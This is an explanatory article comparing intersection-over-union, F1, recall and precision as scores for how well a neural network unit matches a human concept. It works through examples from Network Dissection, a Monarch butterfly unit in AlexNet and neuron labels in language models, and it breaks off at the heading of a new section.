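# Intersection-over-union and F1 as measures of how well a neuron matches a concept, compared with recall and precision

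## Matching a unit in a neural network to a human concept

Intersection-over-union (IoU) and F1 measure how much two sets overlap. Researchers use them to decide whether a unit in a neural network responds to a human concept, such as dogs, brick or the past tense. One set contains the inputs that strongly activate the unit, and the other contains the inputs where the concept is present. Both measures equal 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no members. Recall and precision each check the match in only one direction. Recall is the fraction of inputs containing the concept that strongly activate the unit, and precision is the fraction of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept.

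A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "kitchen", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, repeats the same calculation at every position in the image. The results form a channel, which is a coarse map of where the activation is high.

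A "unit" is any part of a network that gives one number per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word in this broad sense, which includes more than neurons and channels. A linear probe is a unit because it outputs a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights that researchers have fitted to detect a chosen property. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is also a unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's activations as many features, few of which are active on any input. An attention head is not a unit because it outputs a list of numbers.

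Training adjusts a network until its outputs are good, but nobody assigns meanings to its units, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each unit responds to. Labelling units with concepts helps people check how a model reached an answer. If an image classifier outputs "kitchen", for example, the labels can show whether units for stoves and sinks were active or only a unit for the photographer's watermark. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used labelled units to explain single predictions and counted the distinct concepts in a layer to compare networks. A wrong label is harmful because it misleads anyone who relies on it about how the model works.

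Zhou and colleagues tested whether single units match human concepts by rotating a layer, which means replacing its units with random mixtures of them. A rotation keeps all the information in the layer, so the network can still classify as well, but it can destroy the matches with human concepts. In those networks, particular units therefore matched concepts better than arbitrary directions through the layer would have. The matches can be less clear in language models. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, point out that one neuron may capture several concepts at once and that different sets of neurons may learn the same concept. A label can thus be partly right, so researchers need to measure how well it fits.

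### From activations to an overlap score

Published methods for matching a unit to a concept follow much the same procedure, even when they look unrelated. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 of them into a single scheme. Network Dissection, the method of Zhou and colleagues, is a good example to follow from start to finish because every step is explicit.

Matching a unit to a concept begins with a probing dataset, the set of inputs on which the researcher compares the two. Zhou and colleagues built one called Broden by merging five annotated image collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes, each with at least ten sample images. Other researchers use the model's own training or validation data. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the inputs used to test a label should be different from those that suggested it, because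 otherwise the label may fit chance features of the first sample and still score well.

The researcher then runs every input through the network, without further training or changes to the network, and records the unit's activation for each one. This list of numbers is the activation vector. A second list, the concept vector, records whether each input contains the concept, in the same order.

IoU and F1 need a yes or no for each input, both for the unit and for the concept. Activations vary in degree, so the researcher has to choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Zhou and colleagues set theirs so that the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations pass. Concept labels are usually easier to convert. When a label is a fraction, such as 0.8 because four out of five raters saw a dog, Oikarinen and colleagues count the concept as present if the fraction is at least one half. The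 active set, A, contains the inputs for which the unit is active, and the concept set, C, contains those for which the concept is present.

Every input now falls into one of four cells: the unit is active and the concept is present, only the unit is active, only the concept is present, or neither. An invented example has 1,000 photographs, one unit and the concept "dog".

| | Dog in the photograph | No dog | Total |
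|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 40 (both) | 10 (unit only) | 50 |
| Unit inactive | 20 (concept only) | 930 (neither) | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

A has 50 members, C has 60, and they share 40. IoU is the number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one, which is 40/70, or about 0.57. F1 is twice the number in both sets divided by the sum of the two set sizes, which is 80/110, or about 0.73. Neither calculation uses the 930 photographs in the last cell, the true negatives.

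A channel's activation map is coarser than the photograph, so Zhou and colleagues interpolate the map to the resolution of the labels. For each pair of unit and concept, they add up the intersections and the unions over all images that have labels of the relevant kind, then divide the total intersection by the total union to get one IoU. If a collection has only texture labels, they don't show where the dogs are, and counting its images as dogless would put false entries in the table.

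### Where the concept labels come from

The concept vector can come from four kinds of source, and each adds its own errors to the table. One is an annotated dataset such as Broden, which already contains the labels. Its vocabulary is fixed in advance, so, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it.

Human raters can judge any concept that fits into a phrase, but their time costs money, so researchers tend to show them only the inputs on which the unit is most active. In the invented example, the raters would see the 50 photographs in the top row but not the 20 photographs of dogs on which the unit was inactive. Their answers would be enough to calculate recall (40 of 50), but not IoU or F1.

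A third option is to have another model produce the labels, which are then called pseudo-labels. This works for any concept and any number of inputs, but the labels include that model's mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues classify a well-known 2023 method by Bills and colleagues as an example of this approach. In that method, a language model is given a proposed description of a neuron and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each piece of a text. These predictions serve as the concept vector.

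Finally, researchers can generate the inputs. For the concept "dog", they prompt an image generator for dogs, label every output as containing a dog, and label ordinary images from a dataset as not containing one. But many ordinary images do contain dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues observe that the concept vector is therefore missing some of its positive labels, possibly a large share, so a unit that correctly responds to the dogs in ordinary images appears to make errors. As one fix, they propose having a separate model label all the images, both generated and ordinary.

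Besides the source, the researcher chooses the level at which to compare. Network Dissection compares pixels, so each "input" in the table is one pixel in one image. Work on language models often compares tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For IoU, Fan and colleagues describe one mask that marks the tokens on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold and a second that marks the tokens that belong to the concept. The score is the overlap of the two masks. The coarsest level is the whole input, where each image or text gets a single yes or no.

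The meaning of a high score depends on whether it is computed over whole images or over pixels. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and most of the dogs in the probing dataset stand on lawns. The unit may match the concept "dog" very well when scored by image but poorly when scored by pixel, because it activates on the grass beside the dog rather than on the dog itself. Image-level and pixel-level scores are therefore not comparable, even when both are called IoU.

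### Choosing a label and judging one

Researchers use the score in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to choose a label for a unit. Network Dissection computes the unit's IoU with every concept in the Broden dataset and keeps the concept with the highest IoU. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a unit always gets a best label, even if the match is poor.

The other use is to judge whether a given label is good enough to believe, which depends on the size of the score. Zhou and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept only if the IoU exceeds 0.04, a low cut-off on a scale that runs to 1. They do not present it as a natural boundary, and they report that other cut-offs changed how many units qualified as detectors in each network but left the ranking of the networks stable. They also regard the IoU as comparable across networks, which is reasonable as long as the dataset,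 the threshold and the level of comparison stay fixed. If these differ between two studies, an IoU of 0.1 may mean quite different things in each.

Fan and colleagues fix a concept, such as a part of speech, and rank the neurons of a language model by their IoU with it. Network Dissection does the reverse, ranking concepts by their IoU with a fixed unit.

Most units have no known correct label against which to judge a proposed one, and Fan and colleagues consider it impractical to create a set of correct labels. Some researchers have asked people to describe neurons and then measured how close a proposed label comes to the human wording. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust this method because it relies on each unit having a single right description. Many units respond to several things, or to a graphical pattern with no name.

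Zhou and colleagues tested descriptions of units with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Raters saw fifteen images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from other people and some from Network Dissection, but the raters did not know which. Human-written phrases received 91% approval in the deepest convolutional layer tested and 76% in the second layer, where colours and textures dominate, so even descriptions by people are less reliable for simple visual patterns. The two kinds of label could also differ without either being absurd. For one unit, people wrote "windows", while the concept with the highest IoU was the texture "chequered". For another, they wrote "horizontal lines", while the top concept was "crosswalk". If labels exist for both candidates, an overlap score can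 at least compare how well each one picks out the inputs that activate the unit.

### What activates a unit and what the unit does

All of this concerns how the input determines the unit's activation. Oikarinen and colleagues say a label should be a human-readable approximation of that relationship, so that a person can tell from the label which inputs will produce a high activation and which will not. Other explanations describe how the unit affects the model's output.

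A unit can match a concept closely and still have little effect on the model's answers. It might be active on nearly every dog and almost nothing else, and so have an IoU close to 1, while the later layers give its activation hardly any weight. To learn whether the unit matters for the model's answers, a researcher would have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. This section covers only what makes a unit fire.

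### The origins of the measures

IoU is the Jaccard index, named after the Swiss botanist Paul Jaccard. *The wonder of the Jaccard coefficient* (Podani, 2021) traces it to a footnote from 1901. Jaccard was comparing the plants of two Alpine districts, one with 470 species and the other with 350. They shared 295 species and had 525 in total, so he divided 295 by 525, which gives about 0.56. Podani went through Jaccard's publications and found that Jaccard never wrote the index as a formula with symbols.

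F1 is also called the Dice coefficient, after the ecologist Lee Dice and his paper *Measures of the amount of ecologic association between species* (1945). Ecologists also call it the Sørensen index. Van Rijsbergen introduced it to the study of document search in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval* that draws on an article he published in 1974. He compared the documents a search returns with the relevant documents, and measured failure as the number of documents in exactly one of the two sets, divided by the sum of the two set sizes. F1 is 1 minus this quantity. In the dog example, the quantity is 30/110, or 0.27, so F1 is 0.73. The same chapter lists a measure by Heine, which simplifies to 1 minus IoU, as a special case of a more general formula.

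## Recall and precision, and why each alone accepts a wrong concept

A label can fail to fit a unit in two ways. The unit may be active on inputs that lack the concept, which lowers recall, or inactive on inputs that have it, which lowers precision. Both measures start from the overlap of the active set and the concept set, written A∩C, and divide its size by the size of one of the two sets:

recall = |A∩C| / |A| = P(concept present | unit active)

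precision = |A∩C| / |C| = P(unit active | concept present)

The bars around a set stand for the number of its members. P(x | y) is the probability of x given y, for an input drawn at random from the probing dataset. In the invented example with 1,000 photographs, recall for "dog" is 40/50, or 0.80, and precision is 40/60, or 0.67.

### Two conventions for the names

These definitions treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Oikarinen and colleagues call this the simulation framing. Someone who knows only the label predicts whether the unit will be active on each input. Recall is the share of the unit's activations that the person predicts, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur.

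One can equally treat the concept as the truth and the unit as a classifier that detects it. A false alarm under one convention is a miss under the other, so recall and precision swap.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Unit as truth | Unit as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|A∩C\| / \|A\| | How many of the active inputs have the concept? | Recall | Precision |
| \|A∩C\| / \|C\| | How many of the inputs with the concept activate the unit? | Precision | Recall |

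Oikarinen and colleagues regard the choice as arbitrary, and papers use both conventions. In the classifier convention, for example, recall is the fraction of dog photographs that activate the unit. From here on, recall always means the share of the active set that has the concept, and values from papers that use the other convention are relabeled to match.

### Why broader and narrower concepts can also score 1

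Recall is 1 exactly when every active input has the concept, so that A lies inside C. Broadening the concept never lowers recall, because A stays the same size and the overlap cannot shrink. If "dog" has a recall of 1 for some unit, so do "mammal" and "animal". The inputs that these broader concepts add all fall in the cell "concept only", which does not enter the calculation. The concept "any image" has a recall of 1 for every unit in an image network.

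Precision is 1 exactly when the unit is active on every input that has the concept, so that C lies inside A. Any narrower concept also lies inside A, so its precision is also 1 as long as at least one input has it. If "dog" has a precision of 1, so do "spaniel" and "sleeping dog". The inputs that have the broader concept but not the narrower one move to the "unit only" cell, which precision does not count.

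The symmetry is not complete, because narrowing a concept does not always raise its precision. It can shrink the overlap as well as the concept set. If the unit is inactive for a third of the dogs, and those are the dogs seen from behind, the concept "dog seen from behind" has a precision of 0. Still, any unit that is ever active has some narrow concept with a precision of 1, such as a description that fits only one of the activating photographs.

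Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both problems with a hypothetical neuron and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so the correct label is "pet".

| Concept | Images with the concept | Of these, active | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 |
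| Pet | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have perfect precision. Only "pet" scores 1 on both, so it is the only one with a perfect F1 and IoU.

In this case the wrong concepts only tie with the right one, but they can score higher when the neuron matches the right concept less perfectly. If the neuron is also active on the bear, recall for "pet" drops to 3/4 while recall for "animal" stays at 1, so a researcher who picks the label with the highest recall will choose "animal". If the neuron is instead active on only the cat and one of the dogs, precision is 1 for "cat", 0.67 for "pet" and 0.5 for "dog", so a researcher who goes by precision will choose "cat".

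Oikarinen and colleagues think that most real labelling failures are labels that are too broad or too narrow. A label is too broad if it leaves out context required for the unit to respond, as when a unit for flying birds is labelled "bird". It is too narrow if the unit responds to several things and the label names only one of them. A label can also be both too broad and too narrow, when A and C overlap but neither contains the other.

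### Studies that show raters a unit's top images

Rating a unit's top inputs is perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label, according to Oikarinen and colleagues. An early example is *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which compared two image networks of the same design. One was trained to classify objects using 1.3 million photographs, and the other to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries, using 2.4 million.

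For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images with the highest activation and cut each one down to the region that drove the unit. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk named the theme that the images shared, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme on a range from simple colours to whole scenes. The researchers also added three images that did not belong, and workers could not submit the task without rejecting them.

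Zhou and colleagues called the share of images that fitted the theme "precision", because they treated the unit as a classifier and measured the share of its detections that were correct. In the simulation framing, the same quantity is recall, because the 60 images are the active set and recall is the share of the active set that has the concept. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 0.75, so more than 45 of the 60 images fitted the theme for each of those units.

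As in the dog example, the workers' answers fill only the top row of the four-cell table, however careful the workers are. Their answers would be the same whether the dataset held twenty or twenty thousand images that fit the theme but leave the unit inactive. This restriction also makes the method cheap. Sixty judgements per worker are enough for a unit, however large the dataset, whereas Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that labelling a whole dataset for a single pair of unit and label costs about $600.

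The 2014 design also allows broad themes, because the workers chose their wording after seeing the images. If 40 of the 60 images showed dogs and 20 showed cats, the theme "dog" would score 0.67 and miss the cut-off, while "animal" would score 1. For the deepest units they labelled, Zhou and colleagues also compared the regions where the units were active with the outlines of objects in a fully annotated collection of images. They used IoU among other measures and reported that many units did very well. An over-broad theme would score badly there, because the outlines include the objects that the unit misses.

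In the later Mechanical Turk test of Network Dissection's labels, raters saw only the top images, so their 91% approval of human-written phrases in the deepest layer is also close to a measure of recall.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured both recall and precision for the same units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. Every photograph already had a class label, so they could count the images a unit missed without hiring raters.

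For one unit, 59 of the 60 most activating images showed Monarch butterflies, a recall of 0.98, well above the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required. But the collection contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so precision at this threshold was 59/1,241, or about 0.05. The unit's activation was zero on 72 of these photographs. AlexNet classified all 1,241 correctly, so it evidently did not need this unit to be strongly active to recognise a Monarch.

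The 0.05 is a slightly unfair measure of the unit, because 60 images cannot include more than 60 of the 1,241 butterflies. Gale and colleagues therefore also tried the threshold that best separates butterflies from everything else. They chose the one with the highest "informedness", which is the share of butterflies above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The best value for this unit was 0.82, so recall must have been at least 0.82. But they report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else, which puts precision below 0.01. Monarchs made up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs, so even a modest share of the other images far outnumbered them.

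So the same unit and label have very high recall and very low precision at one threshold, and the reverse at another. A researcher could have made the label look good at either threshold by reporting only the higher measure. This unit was not unusually bad. As a stricter test, Gale and colleagues measured the percentage of images in a class that activated a unit more strongly than every image outside the class. The highest percentage among the units they examined was 8%, again for Monarch butterflies.

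They concluded that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They concede that the dispute is partly about words, since someone could defend a lower standard for calling a unit a detector. They guess that the butterfly unit responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarch photographs than in others. If they are right, the scores are evidence against the label "Monarch butterfly", but we can infer little from them about whether a better label exists.

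### "Stop", "don't stop" and other labels for language models

Over-broad labels are also a problem in language models. A well-known example comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) repeats it. A unit activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label that predicts activation on every "stop" gets a high score. The label has perfect recall because every activation falls on a "stop", but poor precision because the unit is inactive on most uses of the word.

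The method of Bills and colleagues includes some random text as well as top-activating text, so one might expect it to catch the mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show why it usually doesn't. The score comes from ten excerpts, five with the unit's highest activations and five drawn at random. Take a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, precision is 0.5. But the error shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". When a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

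1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

for small p. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance is about 0.5%, and in the other 99.5% of cases the bad label can still get a perfect score. The problem is worse for more specific units, because the inputs that would expose an over-broad label are a small part of ordinary text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* makes the same point about larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific.

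Huang and colleagues then measured both precision and recall. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8 with the method of Bills and colleagues. To estimate precision, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases covered by the label, then checked whether the neuron became active when each appeared in a sentence. To estimate recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether the label covered them. They also checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones.

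Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50. On average, about a third of the words a label covered did not activate its neuron, and the label missed about half of the strings that did. Recall was low even though these labels had done well on a score that leans towards recall. This is probably because Bills and colleagues drew half of their excerpts from the very highest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a label could describe a neuron's strongest activations and still miss most of the weaker ones.

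Individual labels often covered text that did not activate the neuron and left out text that did. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labeled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, responded to Einstein but not to Stephen Hawking.

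The figures depend on how Huang and colleagues drew their samples. Each word on a generated list counts equally, so a rare colour such as magenta affects the precision of "colour-related words" as much as a common one. Precision over ordinary text, where common words dominate, could be higher or lower.

Labels whose only fault is being too narrow get less attention, perhaps because they look exact. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a "stop" unit, which it describes as active after both "don't" and "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" would have high precision, since the unit is active every time the label applies, but would miss the activations after "won't".

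*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives a measured example of this. It replaces English labels with short patterns of tokens, some with wildcards, because a computer can check a pattern against a large amount of text with little compute. The method builds each pattern from up to 16 activating passages, cutting a passage down to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, and estimates recall on another 16. For one feature, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Nearly everything they matched activated the feature, so someone who looked at precision alone would have considered it explained, even though the patterns accounted for only a little over half of its activations.

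### One neuron with a different meaning in every dataset

Top-activating inputs can also mislead because the pattern they show may change with the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues discovered this when they repeated an experiment on new data (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They looked at the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

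To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew sentences from four datasets and had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most and others contained random sentences, but the annotators weren't told which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. Yet a neuron had, on average, 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions through the layer had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same as single neurons.

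Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to using only top inputs, which amounts to measuring recall. This is plausible, because if "questions about the meaning of songs" were the right label for neuron 221, the many other such questions on Quora should activate it too, and a precision score would show whether they do. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not measure precision, so we don't know how much of the illusion a precision check would remove.

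A two-sided measure probably would not remove all of the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the narrow range of sentences in each dataset, BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together, and annotators who see patterns too readily. They also found directions that track a concept in one dataset but not in the others. A label for such a direction could have high recall and precision on Quora but low recall and precision on Wikipedia. They recommend testing a label on several datasets, which applies as much to two-sided measures as to one-sided ones.

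### When one side is enough

A single measure is enough when only one of the two errors matters. Suppose someone uses the AlexNet unit to collect photographs of Monarch butterflies from an unlabelled archive. Wrong pictures are a nuisance, but missed butterflies don't matter as long as the unit finds enough. Only recall matters for this purpose, and 59 out of 60 is excellent. Precision matters more if a person will check every flagged image and wants to miss as few butterflies as possible. The looser threshold would then be better, although the person would have to look through about a hundred images for every butterfly.

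One-sided measures are also good for rejecting labels. A perfect match needs both recall and precision to be 1, so a low value of either is enough to rule it out. Since recall takes only a few dozen judgements per unit, a researcher can use it to discard bad labels early and run the more laborious check only on the rest.

Precision is also easy to measure on data from an image generator. A researcher who prompts the generator for dogs gets a sample of the concept set and only has to count how many of the images activate the unit. Ordinary photographs may contain unlabelled dogs, which would distort a measure that uses those photographs as negatives, but this count does not include them. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues consider measures that tolerate missing labels well suited to generated data, though not reliable by themselves. For example, a unit that is active on every image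 would have a precision of 1 for "dog" and for any other concept.

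## How F1 and IoU combine precision and recall

Recall and precision each miss one kind of error, whereas F1 and IoU count both. Let b be the number of inputs in the cell "both" of the four-cell table, u the number in "unit only" and c the number in "concept only". Then:

recall = b / (b + u)

precision = b / (b + c)

IoU = b / (b + u + c)

F1 = 2b / (2b + u + c)

The links between them are easiest to see with the fractions turned upside down:

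1/recall = 1 + u/b

1/precision = 1 + c/b

1/IoU = 1 + u/b + c/b

The reciprocals of recall and precision add up to 2 + u/b + c/b, which is 1 more than the reciprocal of IoU. With P for precision and R for recall,

1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1

For F1, dividing 2b + u + c by 2b gives 1 + (u/b + c/b)/2, which is the average of 1/P and 1/R. Turning this back over gives

F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R) = 2PR / (P + R)

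F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. In the dog example, 1/P is 1.5 and 1/R is 1.25, so IoU is 1/1.75, or 0.57, and F1 is 1/1.375, or 0.73. These match the values calculated directly from the counts.

None of these formulas includes true negatives, so adding 10,000 photographs without dogs on which the unit stays inactive would not change the scores. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) gives the usual reason for wanting this property in document search, which is that a huge number of correctly ignored documents should not inflate the score.

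### The smaller of the two measures sets the limit

IoU can never exceed the smaller of precision and recall. All three divide the same overlap by something, and the union is at least as large as either set alone. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, point out that IoU is therefore not an average of precision and recall, since an average would lie between them. F1 does lie between them, closer to the smaller one. If m is the smaller value, the larger can be anything from m to 1, which gives

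m/(2 − m) ≤ IoU ≤ m ≤ F1 ≤ 2m/(1 + m)

An IoU of 0.5 guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.5. The IoU cut-off of 0.04 in Network Dissection guarantees only that both are at least 0.04. A label exactly at the cut-off could have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.04, or a precision and recall of about 0.077 each.

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, penalizes a low precision or recall far less. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 photographs and someone labels it "Dalmatian". Ten of these are the dataset's only photographs of Dalmatians. Precision is 1, but recall is 0.01, so the label accounts for almost none of the unit's activity.

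| Way of combining P = 1 and R = 0.01 | Score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, (P + R)/2 | 0.505 |
| Geometric mean, √(PR) | 0.100 |
| Harmonic mean (F1) | 0.020 |
| IoU | 0.010 |

Stanford NLP makes the same objection to the arithmetic mean in document search. A system that returns every document has a recall of 1, so the arithmetic mean of its precision and recall is always at least 0.5. The equivalent label for a unit is "any image". For the unit in the dog example, which is active on 5% of the photographs, this label has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. Its arithmetic mean is 0.525, higher than that of a label with 0.5 on both measures, but its F1 is only 0.095.

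Gale and colleagues studied a Monarch butterfly unit. With its 60 most activating images as the active set, the arithmetic mean of precision and recall is 0.52, but F1 is 0.09 and IoU is 0.05. At their looser threshold, F1 is below 0.02 and IoU is below 0.01, so both scores reflect the poor match at either threshold.

This shows that a combined score should penalize a large gap between precision and recall, but not that it must be the harmonic mean. Van Rijsbergen argued for the harmonic mean by assuming that users may give up a unit of precision for a unit of recall, but will not keep making that trade. Christen and colleagues reply that the geometric mean also fits this assumption, and they call the choice of the harmonic mean arbitrary. This seems right as an argument about averages, but when the two things compared are sets, the harmonic mean has the advantage of reducing to a simple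 ratio of counts.

### Why only the right concept scores 1

The case for using F1 or IoU to choose a label rests on three premises:

1. The right concept fits the unit exactly, so that C = A.
2. The right concept is among the candidates.
3. The concept labels and the activation threshold are correct, so that the measured sets are the true ones.

IoU and F1 are each 1 only when u and c are both zero, which means the two sets have the same members. The right concept therefore scores 1, and any candidate with a different concept set scores less. Recall and precision don't guarantee this, since each can also be 1 for a wrong concept.

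For the hypothetical "pet" neuron and its six images, the full set of scores is as follows.

| Concept | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

In every row, IoU equals the smaller of recall and precision. This happens whenever one set lies inside the other, because either recall or precision is then 1.

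A score can use both sets and still have the problem. The overlap coefficient, another measure from ecology, divides the overlap by the size of the smaller set. This equals the larger of precision and recall, so all four concepts in the table would score 1.

The least realistic premise is that the right concept fits exactly. Few neurons match any concept perfectly, so a researcher needs a measure that still works when the match is only close. If the neuron is also active on the bear, "animal" has the highest recall, but "pet" has the highest IoU, at 0.75 compared with 0.67 for "animal". If the neuron is instead active on only the cat and one of the dogs, "cat" has the highest precision, but "pet" again has the highest IoU, at 0.67 compared with 0.5 for "cat" and 0.33 for "dog".

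When a unit matches one concept closely, only concepts that overlap heavily with that one can have a higher IoU. The quantity 1 − IoU is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two sets is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose a unit's IoU with "dog" is 0.8, a distance of 0.2. If dogs make up less than 60% of the mammals in the dataset, the distance between "dog" and "mammal" is more than 0.4. The unit must then be more than 0.2 away from "mammal", so its IoU with "mammal" is below 0.8. A concept that nearly coincides with "dog" could still score higher. The same limit applies to F1, because it ranks concepts in the same order as IoU.

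The arithmetic mean also equals 1 only when precision and recall are both 1, so the argument from the three premises applies to it too. The harmonic mean is better only when no candidate is perfect, but this is nearly always the case.

If the right concept is not among the candidates, the closest candidate gets the highest score. Without "pet" on the list, the neuron's label would be "dog", with a fairly high F1 of 0.8.

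Errors in the labels or the threshold can also change which concept scores highest. If the annotators had forgotten to label the cat as a pet, "pet" and "dog" would have the same concept set and tie at an IoU of 0.67. If the threshold were so high that only the two dogs counted as active, "dog" would score 1 and "pet" 0.67. A perfect score shows that the label fits the active set, but this means little if the threshold is poorly chosen.

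The argument also assumes that the probing dataset contains inputs that distinguish the candidate concepts. The six images include one flamingo and no other birds. A neuron active on that image alone would have an IoU of 1 with "flamingo", "bird" and "pink animal". No overlap measure could be used to distinguish these concepts without more varied inputs.

### F1 and IoU rank any two labels alike

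F1 can be calculated from IoU without going back to the counts. Dividing the top and bottom of 2b / (2b + u + c) by the union, b + u + c, turns the numerator into 2·IoU. The denominator becomes 1 + IoU, because it is the union plus one more b. So

F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU)

IoU = F1 / (2 − F1)

The first formula equals 2 − 2/(1 + IoU), so F1 rises whenever IoU rises, and the two measures rank pairs of unit and concept in the same order. Oikarinen and colleagues prove this relation and report both measures in a single row when they compare how well different measures order labels.

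*An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) illustrates the same point by plotting both scores for four classifiers on three public datasets as the classification threshold moves from 0 to 1. The curves for the two scores had slightly different shapes, but any two classifiers swapped rank at the same threshold on both scores.

The choice between F1 and IoU is therefore mostly a matter of habit. According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, computer vision researchers tend to prefer IoU and medical imaging researchers the Dice coefficient, and combining them adds no value.

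F1 is nearly double IoU when both are small and almost equal to it when both are near 1. The difference is largest when IoU is about 0.41 and F1 is about 0.59.

| IoU | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |

Switching from IoU to F1 therefore requires converting the cut-off too. An F1 cut-off of 0.077 accepts the same labels as an IoU cut-off of 0.04, whereas an F1 cut-off of 0.04 would roughly halve the required overlap.

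### Averages can disagree

Identical rankings of single pairs do not carry over to averages. Suppose a researcher compares two layers, each with two labelled units.

| | IoU of each unit | Mean IoU | F1 of each unit | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Layer 2 | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.95, 0.21 | 0.58 |

Layer 2 has a slightly higher mean IoU, but layer 1 has a clearly higher mean F1. The rankings differ because F1 rises steeply with IoU at first and then flattens out. Raising IoU from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.18 to F1, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.05. An excellent unit therefore offsets a poor one less in mean F1 than in mean IoU.

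*Metrics reloaded* says that aggregated F1 and IoU values can in theory produce different rankings, but should produce the same ranking in most applications. The rankings are most likely to differ when the means are close and scores vary much more in one group of units than in the other. Neither mean is the correct one, but a researcher can avoid choosing between them by counting the units above a cut-off, as Network Dissection does, because converting the cut-off from one measure to the other gives the same count. The median also avoids the problem when the number of units is odd, because both measures put the same unit in the middle.

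Christen and colleagues report the view of David Powers, a computer scientist, that averaging F1 scores makes no sense because F1 does not stand for any real property of the thing measured. An average of precisions is at least an average of proportions. The objection is weaker against IoU, which is also a proportion, although a mean of IoUs gives a unit with a tiny union as much weight as one with a huge union.

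### Pooling the counts or averaging over images

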